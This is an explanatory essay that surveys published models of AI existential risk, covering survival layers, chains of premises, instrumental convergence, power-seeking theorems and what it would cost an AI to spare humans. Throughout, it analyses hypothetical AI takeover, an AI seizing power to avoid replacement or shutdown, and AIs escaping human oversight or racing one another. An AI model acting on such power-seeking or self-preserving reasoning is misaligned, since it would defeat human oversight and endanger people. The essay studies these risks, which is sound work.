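Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The errors come from the probabilities people choose, and they can affect a list of requirements for survival as easily as one for disaster.

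Bensinger also reproduces a conversation on whether doubting the whole model should make a pessimist more hopeful. Aryeh Englander argued to Yudkowsky that several informed people have models with much lower risks, and that giving those models some weight should lower the overall estimate of risk. For example, if someone gives 80% weight to a model with a 5% chance of survival, and 20% weight to models with an 80% chance, the combined chance is 20%. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can create a chance of success by collecting optimists. Some people would be optimistic even in a doomed world, so their existence is little evidence that the risk is low. That is a reason to examine the optimists' arguments before giving them weight, but it does not justify giving them none. Soares reserves some probability for his model being badly wrong.

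### Any one of four layers

In a 2025 model by Cappelen and two fellow philosophers, humanity needs only one thing to go right to survive. They start with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then discuss four "survival stories", each describing a way one of those two claims could be false. They treat these stories as imperfect layers of protection, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity.

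In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The main reason to doubt this scenario is that AI has improved steadily as developers have used more computing power, and AI systems can help to improve AI. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and industry could be dangerous enough. Some critics reply that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles may matter for decades, but their question covers thousands of years.

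In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI dangerous. Decision-makers would have to accept that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then coordinate with rivals who would gain by continuing the research. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents may not be enough and huge ones are less likely. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents held back nuclear power, but neither case shows that a ban could last for a thousand years. Soares is more pessimistic. He regards the pandemic as a warning of this kind and thinks governments responded to it incompetently.

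The alignment layer holds if powerful AI systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Even an AI that cared only about abstract mathematics, and not about people, might qualify. Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles. Companies will train AI workers to serve some people's interests against others'. Competition for resources and human attempts to keep control could bring even an indifferent AI into conflict with people (Rory Svarc, a critic of their paper, objects that conflict need not end in destruction). And if an AI left for space without harming anyone, its makers would build another that they could use.

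The last layer is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that tries to destroy them. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have only about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times as new capabilities appear. They also expect developers to treat each period of safety as a reason to build something more powerful.

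To get a probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that the layers fail, each time assuming that the earlier layers have already failed. They apply this to five imaginary people, whose estimates of success for each layer are as follows:

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
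| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's result, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

The paper's calculations contain two slips. First, the paper describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each layter a 5% to 25% chance of success, and puts this person's probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The correct range is 32% to 81%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. A lower bound of 24% would require a 30% chance of success per layer. Second, the paper gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three.

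Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires great confidence. To keep the risk to 5% or less, someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity must also believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, but it is weak evidence that the risk is 5%. Many people say 50% when they have no idea, and multiplying four such answers gives 6.25%. A fifth layer at 50% would reduce that to about 3%. Yudkowsky's warning about long lists applies here too, except that a longer list now makes destruction look unlikely.

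Correlation between the layers makes survival less likely in this model, where one success is enough, although it makes survival more likely when everything has to go right. Suppose there is no technical plateau, and that a ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of succeeding in a competent world but only a 20% chance otherwise. If the chance of a competent world is again 30%, each layer has an average chance of 38%. Treating the layers as independent puts the probability that all three fail at 24%, but the true figure is 36% because they tend to fail together. The method of Cappelen and colleagues allows for this in principle, since each estimate assumes that the earlier layers have failed. In practice, whoever makes the estimates has to imagine a world in which a ban and alignment have both failed, and lower their confidence in oversight far enough.

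### Several routes, each with its own requirements

The two models are less opposed than they look. Soares's conditions mostly describe one route to survival, in which a careful organisation builds an aligned AGI and uses it to protect the world. Cappelen and colleagues' layers describe several routes, but each has its own requirements. A ban, for example, works only if people recognise the danger, value safety over profit, coordinate across the world and then keep the ban in place.

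A fuller model would therefore have several routes, each with several requirements. As an invented example, suppose there are four routes with three requirements each, and every requirement independently has a 70% chance of being met. Each route then has a 34% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 81%. With ten requirements per route, those figures fall to less than 3% and only 11%. The answer depends on how many separate routes exist and how demanding each one is.

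The two models also define success differently. Soares asks what it would take for good people to use AI to make things go well. Cappelen and colleagues ask what it would take for AI not to destroy humanity, and their alignment layer includes some outcomes in which people have lost control of the world. AIs might take over world government but otherwise leave people to flourish, people might escape to a colony on Mars, or people might worship the AI that rules them. In some of these outcomes, an AI has already taken over but has no wish to kill everyone. Much less has to go right for outcomes like these than for the one Soares describes.

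### Chains that lead to destruction

Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky and noticed that Yudkowsky and the interviewer each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The interviewer thought many things would all have to happen for humanity to go extinct, so preventing any one of them would save us, while Yudkowsky thought many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive, so any one failure would be fatal.

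Before Cappelen and colleagues, philosophers usually estimated the risk by setting out a chain of premises that leads to disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of this table shows the chance that each premise is false, given the same assumption.

| Premise | Probability | Chain breaks |
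|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 35% |
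| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 60% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He was aware of the dangers Yudkowsky had described, so he rewrote the argument in fewer steps. With three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. When he used low and high estimates for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. In that form, as with the four layers, a single success at any step is enough.

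People can accept the same chain of steps and still disagree about the risk. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review his report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the report into an interactive model, gives the median of the reviewers' results as 9.15% but describes the variation as tremendous. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into steps.

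In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung set out his own chain of premises for AI permanently disempowering humanity by 2100. The premises are that humanity will be able to build AI capable of doing this, that somebody will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. Success then follows almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" only if it would succeed when it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise. Many people who accept that AI will become very powerful would still doubt that it could defeat all human resistance. Dung leaves readers to supply their own probabilities.

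### A floor and a ceiling

In a 2025 commentary on the survival-story paper, Dung explained that a destruction story describes only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so its probability is a lower bound on the total risk, since there may be other ways. The probability that all the listed survival stories fail is an upper bound, because humanity might survive in some way that nobody has listed.

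Carlsmith accepts this about his own estimate, noting that a catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) suggests that the risk omitted in this way could be large. It sorts AI-related disasters by how intense competition is, how quickly AI advances, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, it estimates about a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe. Half of this comes from losing control of an AI, and the rest from other disasters, such as AI-assisted nuclear wars and pandemics. The paper starts with a 26% chance of any AI-related catastrophe, derived from public forecasts and an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and uses the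 classification only to divide up this figure.

Dung suggests using both methods together. If someone's destruction stories add up to 8%, and the chance that all their survival stories fail is 30%, the probability of destruction should lie between those figures. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. A person can make this check without having thought of every possible future.

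The bounds are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Someone who lists ten separate destruction stories and gives each 5%, when 1% would be accurate, will get a "lower bound" of 50% for a risk that may be little more than 10%. Both bounds must also concern the same event and the same deadline. Carlsmith's 5% and the alignment fan's 21.6% do not form a range because Carlsmith estimated permanent disempowerment by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues use a much longer horizon and a different definition of disaster.

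Dung's main example of a missing survival story is a world with many powerful AIs, all or most of them misaligned. None could destroy humanity alone, because the others might stop it. He compares this with the present, in which no individual can kill everyone, and the few who might want to would struggle to organise a large enough group. In this story, no plateau has occurred, the AIs are not aligned, and people may be unable to oversee them. Cappelen and colleagues mention such a stalemate, but only as an extreme case of oversight. Dung considers that a stretch, since they define oversight as something people do.

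Dung explains that adding a fifth story called "anything else" would complete the list but not solve the problem, because nobody can judge the probability of a category without some idea of what it contains. Stretching the definition of oversight to include the stalemate does not help, for the same reason. If people were not thinking about rival AIs when they gave oversight a 40% chance, that estimate does not account for rival AIs.

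In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and are happy to add a fifth story about multiple AIs. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might not, such as illness or the lack of a babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but this would be unusual, so the estimate should be fairly reliable.

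The comparison assumes what is in dispute. People know why guests miss parties because they have often seen it happen, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. Leaving out a survival story can also change the estimates noticeably. If rival AIs had a 20% chance of protecting humanity after the other four layers had failed, the alignment fan's estimate would fall from 21.6% to 17.3%, and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%.

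In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues also change Dung's example, mostly discussing a world in which *aligned* AIs restrain the misaligned ones. In a simple version, the AIs bargain instead of fighting, and each group gets resources in proportion to its numbers. If a quarter of the AIs were aligned (an invented figure), humanity would survive with about a quarter of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a single AI with a one in four chance of being aligned, which would give humanity a one in four chance of surviving.

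Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt this comforting result. The AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone despite the others, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe made them somewhat less capable. These reasons don't address the case in which every AI is misaligned, which Dung had explicitly allowed for. In that case no AI bargains on people's behalf, and people are safe only as long as the AIs obstruct one another.

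### Ruin without extinction

All these models measure something broader than extinction. Soares does not define "ruin" precisely, but avoiding it requires that people be able to use AI to make things go well. Carlsmith's last two premises concern disempowerment, and he notes that an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Developers might remove an AI's willingness to harm people directly but fail to stop it from seeking power. That AI could make all of Carlsmith's premises true without killing anyone.

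Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, in reply to another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, that even their broad definition of destruction leaves out a future in which people live on in lasting misery. Dung's conclusion covers any permanent disempowerment. He thinks extinction is the most likely form, because he finds it hard to see why an advanced AI that did not need human labour would keep people alive, but the probabilities of his premises do not depend on this separate argument.

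Responding to Soares's post, the commenter titotal objected that misalignment need not lead to extinction, and complained that Soares had not listed as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar, citing AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go against itself for about 72 hours and surpassed what humans had learned in 2,500 years. The example supports the claim that an AI could defeat humanity, but it is not evidence of how the AI would treat people afterward.

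Two people might therefore agree about every layer, accept the alignment fan's 21.6%, and still disagree about extinction, because they disagree about what a powerful AI would do with people who could no longer stop it. If one thinks that four-fifths of the futures in that 21.6% end in extinction, and the other thinks one-fifth do, their probabilities of extinction are about 17% and 4%.

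## Why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them

An AI could kill everyone without hating them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity, giving human survival no weight for or against, would destroy all life that originated on Earth. Soares was answering people who think such an AI would leave humanity alone because it would have no particular reason to go out of its way to kill anyone.

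His argument assumes that the AI can achieve its goals better or faster with more energy and matter. Living things contain both. Just as animals eat plants and other animals for fuel, an AI could burn the whole biosphere to think faster or launch space probes sooner. Small gains in speed matter to an AI that wants to spread, because the universe is expanding and every delay puts more galaxies permanently out of reach.

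Soares argues that an indifferent AI could mine asteroids and still consume the biosphere, so people would not be safe just because the Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's energy. The AI would have reason to consume the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used. Taking the Sun's energy would also be fatal. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, the Earth would freeze and people would die even if the AI left the Earth alone.

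Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another that could threaten the first. The AI could try to watch everyone, but clever people would keep trying to evade the surveillance, and Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them.

He also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful, since a sufficiently capable AI could build better workers and trading partners. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and horses remain because some people enjoy having them.

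### Bodies and side effects

Human bodies would be a weak motive for an AI to kill people, although Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter there contain about 100 million joules of chemical energy. Burning all living matter would therefore provide a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight. People are a very small part of that matter. A human body holds roughly half a billion joules, so all eight billion people together contain about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in half a minute.

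Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on Soares's post. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible. He thinks the damage that rapid industrial growth would do to the Earth's climate is much more important than the Dyson sphere, and much more plausible.

Waste heat from industry is one way an indifferent AI could kill people. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If AI-run industry used nuclear power and doubled its energy use every year, starting from humanity's current level, after ten years its heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the planet by roughly 10°C. Three years later it would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the surface would be far too hot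 for people.

Industrial side effects are a stronger reason to expect extinction than the harvesting of human bodies, because an AI building as fast as it could would overheat the planet unless it made an effort not to, while harvesting bodies would take extra effort. The side effects could kill everyone even if the AI had no use for people's bodies or possessions. The AI might limit the damage for its own reasons, since computers are easier to cool in space, but it would not base the limit on what human bodies can tolerate. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth livable would take very little of the AI's resources. If so, even a faint wish to keep people alive would be enough.

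### No concern and total power

The argument therefore depends on the AI having both no concern for people and effectively total power over them. A chess program has no concern for people, but it is too weak to hurt them. An all-powerful AI that slightly preferred people to live could spare them by slowing its industry down or moving it elsewhere.

When commenters listed reasons why an AI might care a little about people, Soares replied that his post covered only indifferent AIs, and that arguing for extinction also requires showing that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, but he did not argue for that there.

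His paper with Benson-Tilsen gives both assumptions a mathematical form. It divides the universe into regions and scores the final state of each one. The agent wants the highest total:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

If humans live in region *h*, an agent is indifferent to them when U*ₕ* is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan for such an agent still takes resources from the region if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, and if it can collect them without a lasting loss.

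The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about what happens in the human region, as long as it cares less than it would gain from the humans' resources. Suppose the agent can score 1,000 without those resources and 1,001 with them. If the best and worst possible states of the human region differ by half a point, the agent will still take resources. If they differ by two points, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

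The theorem is weaker than it looks, because an agent that put up one solar panel in the Sahara would satisfy it. In the paper's toy example, the agent strips the human region almost bare, but only because it has a use for nearly every unit of energy there. The model also assumes an agent that finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an AI might do best by trading with people while it was not much stronger than humanity as a whole, but they expect it to stop trading once it could get far more by force.

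### Instrumental convergence

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to acquire resources, improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, and protect themselves from harm. He called these behaviors "drives" because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. It holds that certain things, such as survival and resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

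Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Some things would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

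Only Gallow's example does much to weaken Soares's argument. An indifferent AI might find that taking the Earth apart was slow, risky or a distraction, but it would have no scruples about people, so nothing like Thorstad's reason would stop it. Thorstad's objection applies to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that an AI would be so indifferent.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes a similar distinction in his criticism of the survival-story paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. A father needs some power and money to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish how much power an AI would want, or how it would weigh power against its other goals. Svarc argues that predicting destruction requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the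 AI's best chance of getting what it wants all things considered, even if this destroys humanity.

He compares AIs with nation-states. States plan for the long term, favour some people over others, and come into serious conflict. Few people would conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. They would want to know how it would happen, with what weapons, and what the people controlling those weapons were like.

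In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to Svarc's general point but argue that states differ from AIs. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously damage the other, and people may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AIs. Cappelen and colleagues' forecast also covers thousands of years, and over that time even nation-states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

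The point about deterrence is right, and it applies fully after a takeover, when people have nothing left to threaten. Without deterrence, the AI would have one less reason to hold back, but it would still need a reason to attack, or a project that killed people as a side effect. Powerful states often leave weak neighbours alone, but Cappelen and colleagues note that a state may care at least modestly about people in other countries. An indifferent AI would not, so the comparison with states gives little reason to expect that the AI Soares describes would spare people.

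The long time span also matters, mainly because industry grows and less because each year carries some chance of extinction. An AI that had no use for farmland ten years after taking over might have one after five hundred.

### If nobody knows what the AI wants

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by assuming we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent would want. He imagines such an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each outcome gets a score for how well it would satisfy her. No outcome has a higher expected score than any other, and learning one score gives no information about the rest. He then asks which choices Sia is likely to make if she is perfectly rational.

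Given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more than two, however, some can be more likely than others to be her first choice, and Gallow finds three biases. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions, she tends to keep her present desires. She also tends to favour choices that allow her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement.

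The bias towards keeping later choices open is the most relevant to human survival. Suppose Sia will see ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one. The chance that she wants the first prize most is one in ten, so there is a 90% chance that she lets it go. Similarly, if she were equally likely to prefer any of ten plans, and nine of them began with gathering resources, there would be a 90% chance that she began by gathering resources.

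Gallow replies that keeping choices open is not the same as staying alive or gaining power. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires would probably play. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave her more choices. People might interfere with her plans, but dealing with them also creates decisions she would not otherwise face.

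Results like these depend on how a model divides up the options. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down has no further options. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. It is implausible that developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which suggests that counting options is a poor guide to what an AI would do.

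Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow does. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to change their probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same options and more. But in real decisions, an agent usually has to give up some options to gain others, and it may then be impossible to tell which position offers more power without knowing what the agent wants.

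One of his constructions, which has ten possible outcomes, shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Triple one outcome's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (happy with nine of the ten) | 100% chance of a good outcome | 92% |
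| Hard to please (happy with one of the ten) | 11% | 25% |

These uncertainties shrink when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents, unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very large drawbacks. His argument supports fears of an AI takeover more than fears of extinction, because an AI that has already taken over has near-absolute power. Killing everyone would add only whatever power people could still take from it, and would remove any options that need living people, unless the AI could recreate people. Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others. Several agents can sometimes have absolute power over the same thing, as when friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested.

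### Goals that need few resources

Soares's argument about energy applies only to goals that an AI can achieve better with more resources. As an exception, Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or taking people apart would just delay the delivery. Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible.

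An AI like this would rarely take over the world, because it would have little to gain. If an AI does take over, we should therefore expect it to want more than the milk-fetcher does. But an AI could also seize power to protect itself. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people may constantly destroy AIs, replace them with better models and take what they produce. An AI that took over to escape this might want little afterwards except to go on running, and it would not need to heat the planet or block out the Sun for that. It would still have good reason to worry about people building a rival, although destroying the chip factories might be enough to stop them.

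An AI with modest goals may still want to be very sure of achieving them. Tarsney expects an easily satisfied agent to want protection against the few outcomes it dislikes. Designers could try to build an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this would be safe, because building a second AI that pursues its goals without restraint might count as a good enough plan.

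People would not necessarily be safer under an AI that disliked change. An AI that wanted the Earth to stay as it was would not cover it with factories, but people change the planet by farming, building and inventing, and the AI might see them as the main threat to what it wanted to preserve. Whether they survived would depend on whether it saw them as part of what it wanted to preserve. Such an AI falls outside Soares's argument because it is not indifferent to what happens on Earth.

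A goal that concerns only one place is less dangerous to people if nobody lives there. An AI that cared only about a crater on the Moon might have little reason to disturb anyone, provided it did not need the Earth's resources. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. This would be worse for people than an AI that wants computing power in general, which it could get by using asteroids. Impatience can also make an AI either safer or more dangerous. The milk-fetcher would not spend time conquering the world, but an AI in a hurry to colonise space would be less willing to slow down to keep the Earth livable.

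Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a jumble of goals, which could include both modest and unlimited ones. If it wanted a quart of milk and as many digits of pi as possible, it would get the milk and could still use every power station on Earth to calculate pi. The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one can always use more resources. But it is also more likely that one concerns people, in which case the AI would not be indifferent to them.

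## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

The main reply to Soares is that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very small concern for them might save them. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of the world economy's annual output is about $100, and he thinks human societies would gladly pay more than that for many goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

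Greenblatt makes the same argument in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks the biggest drawback for the AI would be delay, because it would have to expand its industry a little more slowly to keep people alive. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses that it would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks it would be hours or days if AI advances extremely fast, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

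Neither of them derives the one-month figure, but rapid growth makes a short delay plausible. If AI-run industry doubled every month, an AI could sacrifice half of everything it had built to protect people and recover in a month. If industry doubled every year, recovery would take a year. This assumes the AI can keep growing somewhere other than the Earth's surface. If it needed decades to establish itself in space, keeping the Earth cool could delay it by decades.

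### What a month is worth

For an AI that wants to spread, the price of delay is the galaxies it can no longer reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast they are lost. Light that leaves the Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by about one light year per year, on a scale that allows for the expansion of space. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

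3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. A month's delay therefore costs about one part in 60 billion.

At Ord's rate, an AI loses a trillionth of the reachable universe by waiting about two days and a billionth by waiting five years, so the loss from a month's delay is well within Christiano's range. Greenblatt says the AI would probably lose well under a billionth from the delay, and even after a full year it would lose only a fifth of a billionth.

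Ord finds that the proportional loss is about the same for any spacecraft speed of at least 2% of the speed of light. This result depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. But an AI that could never leave the solar system would lose a similar proportion by leaving a month of sunlight unused. The Sun has roughly 5 billion years left, so a month is about one part in 60 billion of what remains.

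Such an AI would also have to leave the Earth some sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about half a billionth. An AI confined to the solar system would lose nearly thirty times as much by giving up that light permanently as it would from the month's delay. The loss would hardly matter to an AI that could reach other galaxies, because the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars by Ord's estimate.

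With losses this small, security could matter more to the AI than delay. If surviving humans had a one in a billion chance of ruining all its plans, the expected loss would be sixty times the loss from waiting a month. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them. But Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources on security and reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion.

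### The decision rule

Suppose an AI expects to achieve a total value of V if it ignores people. Sparing them would cost it a share *c* of that value, but it would gain H, the value it places on their survival. It does better by sparing them if

(1 − c)V + H > V

which simplifies to H/V > c. The AI spares people if the weight it gives their survival, as a share of everything it could achieve, is greater than the share it would lose.

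If keeping humans alive means giving up one part in 60 billion of its resources, an AI that gives human survival a weight of one in a billion would do it, since that is sixty times the weight needed. At a weight of one in a trillion, it would let the Earth become uninhabitable.

The AI might still keep people alive in a way that uses fewer resources. Redwood Research's notes describe three options. Keeping the Earth habitable would use the most, though Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in a shelter while industry boils the oceans would use less. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or even less.

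An AI that only wanted human minds to continue would have no reason to do more than upload people, however strongly it wanted that and even if it had the resources to do more. To save the Earth as well, it would have to prefer a living planet to a computer full of uploaded people by enough to justify the extra resources. Since Greenblatt counts unwilling uploads as deaths, a sincere preference for human survival that uploads would satisfy could still lead to extinction by his definition.

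### Impatience

An AI would give up far more value by keeping humans alive if it cared more about the near future than the distant future. Economists describe this preference with a discount rate. At 10% a year, a benefit that arrives in a year is worth about 9% less than the same benefit today. This table compares the value lost by a patient AI, which loses only the galaxies that pass out of reach, with the value lost by an AI that discounts at 10% a year.

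| Delay | Patient AI loses | Impatient AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 2 trillion | 0.03% |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 9% |
| 10 years | 1 part in 500 million | 61% |

The impatient AI loses nearly 500 million times as much from a month's delay as the patient one does. Even at a discount rate of 0.001% a year, which would be extraordinarily patient for a human investor, an AI would lose about 50,000 times as much from a month's delay as it would from the loss of galaxies alone.

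Greenblatt points out that most forms of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a conquest that takes years, and more reason to accept whatever people offer it now. So impatience is less of a worry once we assume a takeover has happened.

Impatience also increases an AI's reluctance to wait much more than its reluctance to do things that require no waiting. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, 4% of the power humanity uses today. Growing food and maintaining a shelter would take considerably more. Still, if industry were a thousand times larger than it is now, supplying a shelter might take far fewer resources than an AI would lose by slowing everything down for a month.

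### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. If all the AIs delay expanding by a few days, they lose almost nothing as a group, but an AI that waits alone can lose a large part of its share to the others.

In a hypothetical example, two AIs have equal amounts of industry, which doubles every month, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to what each has built. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival. Its share of the universe falls from a half to a third, so it loses a third of what it would have had. If the stronger AI can destroy the weaker one, the one that paused loses everything. But if both pause, each still gets half, and each loses one part in 60 billion of what it would have had.

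Both AIs might therefore prefer to save humanity but fail, because neither can trust the other to stop. An agreement would take only a tiny share of their resources, but each would need to verify that the other was keeping it. Greenblatt counts such a race as an exception to his argument if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, races are less of a danger, and whether people survive depends more on that one AI's goals.

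### Priorities too small to act on

An AI might also give human survival enough weight to justify the resources it would take, but never act on it. A billionth of a $100,000 salary is a hundredth of a cent, and nobody plans their spending that precisely. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they do. Thinking about such priorities takes more effort than they are worth.

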